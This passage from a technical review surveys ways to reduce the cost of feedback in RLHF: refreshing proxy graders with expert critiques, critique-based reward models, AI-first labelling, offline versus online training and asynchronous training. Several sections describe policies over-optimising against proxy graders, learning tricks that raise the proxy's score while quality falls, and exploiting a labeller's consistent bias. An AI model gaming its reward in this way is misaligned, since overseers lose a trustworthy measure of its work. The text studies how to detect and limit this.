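J is the expert's average score for the finished policy, J₀ the score before training, and J_max the score after direct training. If the stories score 40 before training and 79 after direct training, a method that reaches 71 has a PGR of 31/39, or about 79%.

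*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced performance gap recovered (PGR) to evaluate strong models trained on labels from weaker ones. It set zero at the weak supervisor's performance, so a positive PGR meant the student had outperformed its supervisor. Here zero is the policy's performance before training, so a method can score well above zero without any expert criticism. Training against the original proxy and using the expert only to decide when to stop recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans. A method that uses more expert judgements has to beat those figures to justify them.

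J_max is also a weaker upper bound than its name suggests. Ye and Benton chose by hand where to stop direct training, because of the collapse into repetitive answers described earlier. A method with a PGR of 100% has therefore matched the policy at that stopping point, as scored by the same expert model that supplied the criticism. If direct training exploited some quirk in Opus's judgements, a method that exploited it equally well would also score 100%.

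A high PGR may not carry over to other models either. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a method, invented by AI agents, that recovered 78% of the gap between two small models. When the researchers adapted it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

### Changing the proxy's instructions

The cheapest way to update the proxy is to rewrite its prompt. Ye and Benton gave a strong model ten answers with grades from both the expert and the proxy, and had it write a rubric that would bring the proxy's grades closer to the expert's. They generated 20 rubrics for stories and 10 for plans, compared the grades each produced with the expert's, and averaged the grades from the best three. After every 50 training steps, the expert judged another 100 answers to check for over-optimisation.

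| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Rewriting the policy's prompt, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Rewriting the proxy's prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the proxy, small batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the proxy, large batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

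The rubrics recovered about four times as much of the gap as the original proxy for stories, but did no better than it for plans. (The difference between 35% and 39% is less than one point on the expert's scale.) A more capable model may already grade well enough that a rubric adds little.

The story run used roughly 3,000 expert judgements, almost none of them for writing rubrics. Writing a rubric took ten, while comparing the candidate rubrics took 800 and each check for over-optimisation took 100. Most of the expert judgements this method needs therefore go into checking whether the proxy can be trusted.

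After the first update, new rubrics did not substantially raise the expert's scores in either task. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has trained against a proxy, changing the prompt can no longer correct the proxy's judgement enough. Putting five complete expert gradings in the prompt worked worse than a rubric because the policy over-optimised sooner. Choosing separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% with around 5,000 judgements, but the same approach did not help with plans.

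### Fine-tuning the proxy

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole grading, including the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score itself. At fixed intervals, they collected gradings of the current policy's answers and fine-tuned the proxy again.

The smallest schedule for stories began with 3,000 gradings and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps. The largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000 after every 800 steps. The first batch has to be large because a little fine-tuning made the proxy agree less with the expert than it had with no fine-tuning. Agreement recovered and then rose well above its starting level only with more examples and repeated passes through them. A developer who can collect only a few hundred critiques should therefore probably write a rubric instead.

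The smaller schedules stopped at about 80% mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton kept the reinforcement learning settings fixed so that runs would be comparable, but they think tuning those settings might have prevented the instability. They ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between schedules mean little.

The savings apply only to expert judgements. The developer still pays to generate every story and to have the proxy grade it. At 64 stories per training step, the policy in the smallest schedule wrote 32,000 stories between updates, or about 21 for every story the expert graded.

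### Why written criticism helped

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict the expert's scores without the written feedback, using as many gradings as the largest schedule. In every round, the policy over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but that agreement soon collapsed again.

One reason may be that a score conveys little information. If the true quality of stories had a standard deviation of 10 points, and the expert's noise had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, one score would provide about 1.3 bits of information about a story. A comparison between two stories provides at most one bit. A critique can provide more, because the expert can name the fault and quote the sentence that contains it.

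However, the proxy trained on critiques also wrote a critique before giving each score, while the other proxy gave only a score. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from reasoning before grading rather than from the expert's critiques. Training a proxy that writes its own critiques but learns only from the expert's scores could separate the two effects.

Another variant shows that the expert's scores were unnecessary. The researchers showed the proxy the expert's critique and had it write its own grading. They discarded gradings that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy on the rest without showing it the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap whether or not the expert's score was included. That would suit human experts, who may find it easier to explain a fault than to choose between a score of 61 and one of 64.

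A reward model that chooses between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so rewarding only correct verdicts also reinforces bad reasons that happened to lead to the right choice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with human-written ones. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task.

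They then trained a reward model with a bonus for raising the same main points as the human critique, but only when its verdict was also correct. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The effect on policies was larger. Across four judges, a policy trained with this reward model won 52% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only model, and lost 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so length doesn't explain the gain.

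People do not need to write a critique for every example. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 examples with human critiques and 48,000 with only verdicts. A second model learned from the human critiques to list the points a sound critique should cover, then checked the reward model's critiques against such lists on all 60,000 examples. The resulting reward models outperformed earlier methods, including Wang and colleagues' earlier method, across seven benchmarks.

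A developer can also leave out the reward model and train the policy directly on written feedback. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala et al., 2024) trained a model to write answers that fit a given piece of feedback, much as conditional training uses good and bad tokens. On summarisation, this matched PPO with 20% of the samples. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) adds further rounds in which the model writes answers aimed at positive feedback and then receives new feedback on them. Without a reward model, though, every new answer used in training needs its own feedback.

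### How the proxy and the expert drift apart

Ye and Benton give a rough formula for how much a small training step against the proxy changes the expert's average score. It assumes that the policy follows the replicator equation described earlier:

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{exp}}\, A_{\text{proxy}}\big]$$

Here R_exp is the expert's score and A_proxy is the advantage computed from the proxy's scores. Suppose the expert would give four stories 62, 54, 46 and 38, so the mean is 50. If the proxy gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the average product of A_proxy and R_exp is +8, and training improves the stories. If the policy then learns a trick that appears in the second and fourth stories, and the proxy gives those two +1 and the others −1, the average product is −4, and training makes the stories worse while the proxy's score keeps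 rising.

The researchers tracked this agreement as a correlation between the two sets of advantages. The correlation fell as training went on, and fell faster with proxies that were easier to exploit. It was useful for choosing between similar proxies, but not for predicting whether training would succeed. In later rounds with rubrics, the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. The formula generally overestimated progress, perhaps because failures such as incoherence or runaway length appear suddenly. In one run, the expert's score dropped sharply at step 700, when the stories became extremely long and began switching languages. Measuring the correlation accurately also took on the order of 1,000 expert judgements, which makes it an expensive way to detect problems.

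The clearest evidence that fresh expert gradings help comes from a test that restarted the policy from the beginning with proxies saved from different rounds. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories, but after several hundred steps, the later proxies agreed with the expert better than the earlier ones. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, while the one trained only on the original policy's stories did not. The later proxies were trained on more gradings in total, which may explain part of this, but the similar agreement at the start suggests that the gradings of newer stories mattered most.

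Restarting the policy from the SFT model may be a good idea in any case, because it uses computation but no new judgements. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. In the simulated experiments of Wolf and colleagues, restarting each round was reliable, while policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues also found that the model predicting their critique bonus gradually lost accuracy during training unless it was updated.

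### Choosing which answers to criticise

Ye and Benton found that selecting informative stories for the expert did not improve the proxy's agreement with the expert compared with random selection. They tried picking the stories on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, and those on which the proxy and expert disagreed most. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same stories than it did, on average, between selection rules.

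This is weak evidence against the uncertainty-based selection described in the previous section. The pool contained only about 100 stories, from which each rule picked the handful that would fit in a prompt. The researchers did not try selection for fine-tuning, where a proxy learns from thousands of gradings and redundant ones could waste much more of the budget. The disagreement rule also could not have saved any expert time, because it required the expert to grade the whole pool first.

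### Letting an AI label first

People can also correct a cheaper labeller's mistakes. Constitutional AI divides the labelling by subject, with AI judging harm and people judging helpfulness. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead divides it by difficulty. A language model labels every pair of answers, and people then relabel the pairs it probably got wrong.

To find the pairs that people should label, the method trains a reward model on all the AI labels and compares each label with the model's scores. Suppose the AI preferred summary A to summary B. If the reward model also scores A far above B, the label is probably right, so the method keeps it. If the model scores A far below B, the label contradicts what the model learned from the others, so the method reverses it. People start by labelling the doubtful pairs whose score gaps are closest to those of the reversed pairs.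 The next reward model trains on the AI labels that look safest and on the human labels, each repeated four times so that the AI labels don't outweigh them. Over several rounds, fewer pairs remain doubtful.

Xu and colleagues used 161,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and 93,000 from TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the method on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. Humans labelled about 9,700 pairs from HH-RLHF (6% of the dataset) and 6,500 from TL;DR (7%). At the earlier prices of $1 for a human label and $0.01 for an AI one, labelling HH-RLHF would cost about $11,000 instead of $161,000.

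On held-out pairs, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% for HH-RLHF, and from 78.8% to 88.0% for TL;DR. In a run that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human corrections raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each trained model's answers to the SFT model's.

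| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as published | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labels beat even a full set of human labels. However, Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for this experiment, and they altered the published ones they used. They first trained a reward model on all the published labels, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as the ground truth throughout.

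They did this because the published labels contain many mistakes and the method would send people the pairs where mistakes are common. But each "human" correction drew on a model already trained on all the labels the method is supposed to avoid collecting. Cleaning also made the labels more consistent with what a reward model can learn, which probably raised the accuracy figures. A developer who buys 6% of the labels from ordinary annotators should expect a smaller gain, unless having far fewer pairs to label makes those annotators much more careful.

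The pairs were also fixed in advance, so RLTHF alone doesn't help when the policy's answers move away from them. A developer could apply it to each new batch of answers, but the AI labeller would have to remain accurate on those answers too. The method assumes that the labeller is right about the easy cases, and trains on those labels without showing most of them to a person. If the policy learned to exploit a consistent bias in the labeller, the mistaken labels would fit the general pattern and appear safe to use without review.

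## Training on older or existing data

Many developers already have judged answers from an older model or a public dataset. If a policy could learn as much from these as from its own latest answers, developers could avoid much of the cost of on-policy feedback. Online training usually works better than training on a fixed dataset, but researchers disagree about why. The reason determines what a developer could use instead of fresh samples.

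### Fresh answers without fresh labels

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from an argument that online training shouldn't help at all. The human comparisons contain everything that RLHF can learn about people's preferences. A reward model can lose some of that information, but neither it nor sampling more answers can add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under idealised assumptions, including that the reward model and the policy can represent the same preferences.

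They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using the open Pythia models. In the offline run, they trained the policy with DPO on human comparisons. For the online run, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and they trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst. Both runs used the same settings and number of updates.

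The online run's win rate was still 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed about the same when both runs had fewer human comparisons. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, so the offline stage could serve as a warm start.

The experiment used no new human labels. Having the policy write 250,000 summaries for 10,000 posts would cost at most $50 at the earlier price of $0.0002 per 1,000-token answer, while another 10,000 human comparisons would cost about $10,000. The experiment is therefore evidence that fresh answers help, but it did not test fresh human judgements. It also covers only one round of online training, and a policy that trained for much longer against the same reward model would probably over-optimise.

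### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online run barely helped, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from more training data. Online training after offline DPO still helped when all the labelled answers came from the SFT model, so the benefit doesn't depend on a varied set of human comparisons.

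They favour the explanation that a reward model that judges text is easier to learn than a policy that writes it. Checking a path through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding the path requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a fairly simple rule may be enough to recognise a good summary. Once the reward model has learned that rule, reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that score well under it, whereas DPO searches among all policies for one that fits the comparisons.

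Some of their measurements support this. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one as large as the policy. The reward implied by a DPO-trained policy predicted held-out preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the summaries were two words long, and online training raised the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a specific human-written summary. A judge then has to know the human summary, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement on this task, although another pass of offline DPO raised the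 score slightly.

The ROUGE-L result is more convincing than the result for two-word summaries, because summaries that short leave any method less room to improve. The explanation also implies that enough human comparisons should close the gap, but the dataset was apparently too small to show this. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have an even larger advantage on long tasks that require planning, but they did not test this.

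### A filter for stored answers

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue in *Humanline* that the source of the answers matters much less if training uses them selectively. Their argument comes from prospect theory, an account of how people judge gambles. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones. In the paper's example, a gamble has a 60% chance of paying $50 and a 20% chance of paying $100, but a person might treat these chances as 50% and 30%.

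Liu and colleagues treat a model's answer as the outcome of a gamble. The size of the outcome is log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write the answer. They argue that training data should follow the probabilities people perceive. The policy's own answers follow these probabilities fairly closely, but answers from a much better or worse model don't.

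To imitate the perceived probabilities, they start with rejection sampling, which keeps or drops each item at random. They show that people would perceive a long answer of probability p as having a probability of roughly p^γ, where γ is at most 1. Since p is the product of the token probabilities, the sampler can consider one token at a time. It compares the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

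with a random threshold. In a limiting case the thresholds stop varying, and the sampler keeps exactly the tokens whose ratio lies in a fixed range. If that range runs from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the rule matches the clipping in PPO and GRPO, which the designers of PPO introduced to keep training stable.

The practical method adds two steps to a loss such as DPO or GRPO:

1. Before calculating the loss, clip every token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48. A token outside this range has no effect on the update.
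2. After calculating the loss but before updating the policy, copy the policy's weights into the reference model. Repeat this every k updates.

If the policy gives a token a probability of 30% and the reference gives it 25%, the ratio is 1.2 and the token counts as usual. If the reference gives it only 5%, the ratio is 6 and the token doesn't count.

This rule doesn't depend on where the text came from. When k is 1, the reference is the policy from one update earlier, so the ratio measures only how much the last update changed the token's probability. The second step also produced most of the improvement. It removes the fixed anchor to the starting model, so the policy can drift further, as with the periodic resets discussed earlier.

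### Matching online scores

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 stored pairs of answers to general instructions. They compared this with online training on about as much data, using the same reward model to label both. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, first adjusted for length, then unadjusted. KTO is related to DPO but learns from answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

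| Loss | Offline | Offline with the two steps | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.40 / 14.13 | 22.19 / 14.70 | 22.45 / 19.47 |
| DPO | 18.07 / 16.07 | 24.82 / 20.18 | 24.96 / 22.99 |
| GRPO | 15.52 / 12.61 | 25.24 / 18.11 | 25.05 / 18.82 |

On the adjusted scores, the modified offline runs match online training for all three losses. The unadjusted scores are less favourable, especially for KTO, where the two steps hardly helped. With a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and DPO, the modified offline run scored 67.45 and online training 66.49 after adjustment, but 61.37 and 74.22 before it. The adjusted scores are probably fairer because judges tend to overrate long answers, but the claim that the two methods perform equally well depends on the adjustment.

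The modified offline GRPO run took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO, while online GRPO took more than 12 times as long, so the modified run was more than six times as fast as the online one. The online runs had to generate and score 98,304 answers. However, unlike many real systems, they did not generate answers and train at the same time. Online GRPO also trained on only two answers per prompt, to keep the comparison even, so it could not perform at its best.

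Not every stored dataset is good enough. When the 27-billion-parameter model trained on answers from Llama 3 8B instead of Gemma 2 9B, its adjusted score was 56.27, ten points below online training. Liu and colleagues found that the best predictor of how well a dataset would work was the probability the starting model assigned to its answers. Training on the least probable quarter of answers gave significantly worse results. Stored answers seem to help most when the starting model could plausibly have generated them, which resembles the coverage condition described earlier.

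The main dataset easily met this condition, because a separate copy of Llama 3 8B had written its answers. Answers from Gemma 2 9B gave the 8-billion-parameter model similar adjusted scores. The conflict with Swamy and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. When GPT-4o labelled answers from their SFT model, offline DPO did about as well as online DPO from the same checkpoint. The online advantage returned only when the offline-trained policy then learned from its own newer answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a trained reward model had also labelled the stored pairs, so the offline runs already benefited from that model. The result shows that a developer can reuse such labels, but it doesn't show that human comparisons would do as well without a reward model.

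Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Instead of sampling answers at every update, they sampled 64 times as many once every 64 updates. This made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. With the two steps added, GRPO reached 59.3% on the test, the same as GRPO with fresh answers at every update. The total number of answers did not change, so sampling this way saved no generation or checking, but it would let generation and training run at the same time. They could update the reference only every 12 to 24 training steps, because updating it at every step made training collapse.

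Whether a mathematics answer is right does not depend on anyone's perception, so the method may work for reasons that have little to do with prospect theory. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception could still matter because the reasoning is written in human language. But they chose the clipping range because it worked best, not from measurements of people. They also say that the match with online training is an empirical pattern and is not guaranteed.

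### Adding new judgements to old ones

A developer can also start with stored preferences and collect new ones only where they add information. Wolf and colleagues' simulations already favoured keeping old comparisons alongside new ones, and two papers from 2024 develop the theory.

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends XPO, the method described earlier that adds an exploration bonus to DPO. In each round, the algorithm obtains one new comparison and adds a random sample of stored ones. It then trains on all of these with XPO's loss. If the sample is empty, the method is the same as XPO.

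Their clearest result concerns a linear model, in which d numbers describe each answer. Stored pairs teach the algorithm about a particular direction in this d-dimensional space if their answers differ enough along it. Let d_hyb be the number of directions that the stored pairs leave poorly covered. After T new labels, the shortfall from the best policy is at most about

$$R_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{d \cdot d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}}$$

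Suppose d is 100 and the stored pairs cover all but 10 directions. The product d·d_hyb is then 1,000 instead of 10,000, so the bound requires a tenth as many new labels. If the stored pairs cover none of the directions, d_hyb equals d and the bound doesn't fall.

Under this guarantee, the stored answers can help even if none of them resembles what the best policy would write, because the algorithm can explore the missing directions itself. The guarantee assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class contains the best policy, and that no policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's by more than a fixed factor. Bose and colleagues point out that the bound falls below the minimum error of any purely online or offline method when d_hyb is much smaller than d. But that minimum doesn't include the factor e^(2R_max), so the comparison shows how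 errors grow with d and T, not how many labels each method needs.

The hybrid method was tested on an artificial problem with 500 possible answers and 500 stored comparisons. Offline methods did poorly with those comparisons, but the hybrid method made good use of them and outperformed purely online methods, even when the stored comparisons were included in its total number of comparisons.

*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) combines stored comparisons with new feedback in the form of numerical ratings. Its algorithm, warmPref-PS, first uses the comparisons to form a probability distribution over possible reward functions. In each round, it draws one reward function from this distribution, chooses the answer that scores highest under it, obtains a rating for that answer and updates the distribution. The method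 could be used to start from the preferences of many people and then adapt to one user.

The algorithm also models how reliable the earlier rater was. One parameter, β (unrelated to the KL penalty weight), measures how deliberately the rater chose. If two answers differ in reward by 0.5, a rater with β = 1 picks the better one 62% of the time, and a rater with β = 10 does so more than 99% of the time. A second parameter measures how close the rater's idea of a good answer is to the true reward. Comparisons from a careless or ill-informed rater therefore change the distribution less.

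This guarantee assumes a known β and a finite set of answers, each with some chance of appearing in the stored comparisons. If the rater knows the true rewards, the number of comparisons sufficient to guarantee finding the best answer from stored data alone grows as 1/μ², where μ is the probability of the rarest answer. That factor is 100 if the rarest answer appears 10% of the time, and 40,000 if it appears 0.5% of the time. For language, where most possible answers are far rarer, the guarantee has little practical meaning.

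In simulations with ten possible answers, even five stored comparisons from a mediocre rater reduced total regret by 25% to 50%. The algorithm still outperformed the alternatives when its assumptions about the rater were wrong. Like the other hybrid experiment, this one did not involve a language model. Swamy and colleagues tested a simple hybrid with language models by continuing online from an offline DPO policy, but they used no exploration bonus and no new human labels.

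### Generating and training at the same time

A developer can also accept slightly old samples to save time. Asynchronous training runs generation and updating at the same time, so the policy learns from answers written by a version from a few updates earlier. If generation takes 65 seconds and updating takes 35 on separate processors, perfect overlap would cut each step from 100 seconds to 65.

Training on older data doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. A reward model or a program still scores every answer, and the reward model needs as much training data as before. If people judged the answers directly, training could continue while they worked, but they would have just as many answers to judge.

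*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch et al., 2024) proposed the approach for RLHF, and newer papers on training systems, such as *DORA* (2026), cite it. Some asynchrony is now common. Lambert describes open-source tools that pass data between separate generation and training processes, and says the main difficulties are keeping training stable and the learning signal useful. Less frequent communication would also make it easier to spread a run across several data centres. Even Liu and colleagues' online runs sampled new answers only once every 32 updates, because sampling at every update was slower and gave worse results.

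The faster the policy changes, the less stale the answers can be. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They varied the learning rate, η, and the number of updates, S, before the new weights were copied to the processors generating answers. Training stayed stable as long as S·η was below a roughly constant limit. Copying the weights every 16 updates instead of every 8 therefore roughly halves the highest safe learning rate. If the policy then needs more updates to learn as much, some of the time saved by copying less often is lost.

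Among runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate could therefore delay a collapse from 400 updates to 800 without preventing it. A longer period of rising reward is not evidence that the run is stable.

These experiments used plain GRPO, and corrections can make much staler answers usable. Algorithms usually compensate for old samples by weighting them according to how much more likely the current policy is to write them than the policy that generated them. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that a few answers with huge weights can dominate an update. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an answer's weight. Eight answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8, but if seven have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight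 of 10, it is 1.8. The paper's method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and also reduces the variance of the updates. Training remained stable with answers from 128 updates earlier.

Reusing old answers may also reduce how many new ones a developer has to generate. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with significantly fewer samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), by contrast, describes a system that generates answers and trains at the same time while keeping every sample on-policy. The system was substantially faster and had comparable training results, so a developer can get some of the benefit without using stale answers.

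### Giving informative prompts more attempts

Another way to save computation is to keep using fresh answers but generate fewer groups with identical rewards, which give GRPO no learning signal. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for rewards of +1 and −1, the size of a prompt's update is at most proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, which is largest when half the answers succeed.

The VIGOR method generates two answers to every prompt, keeps the half of the prompts with the highest reward variance, and generates four more answers to each of those. It repeats this twice more, each time halving the number of prompts and doubling the number of new answers per prompt. For a batch of 64 prompts, each of the four rounds generates 128 answers, for a total of 512. This averages eight answers per prompt, but 32 prompts get only two each, while eight get 30.

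The first selection is fairly crude. If the policy solves a problem half the time, two attempts have a 50% chance of both succeeding or both failing, and the method may then drop one of the most useful prompts in the batch. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, choosing prompts by variance still worked better than choosing them by difficulty or at random. A 3-billion-parameter model reached a target accuracy in mathematics with 2.3 times fewer rollouts than standard GRPO. On programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 1.49 times fewer rollouts to match GRPO's final result, and it ended with 45.7% of problems fully solved, compared with 44.0% for GRPO.

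Programs checked all these answers, so the method saved no human labels. If a language model judged the answers instead, fewer rollouts would also mean fewer judge calls. But such a judge can give different scores to the same answer. The prompts with high variance might then be the ones it judges least consistently, and the method would spend most of its rollouts on those.
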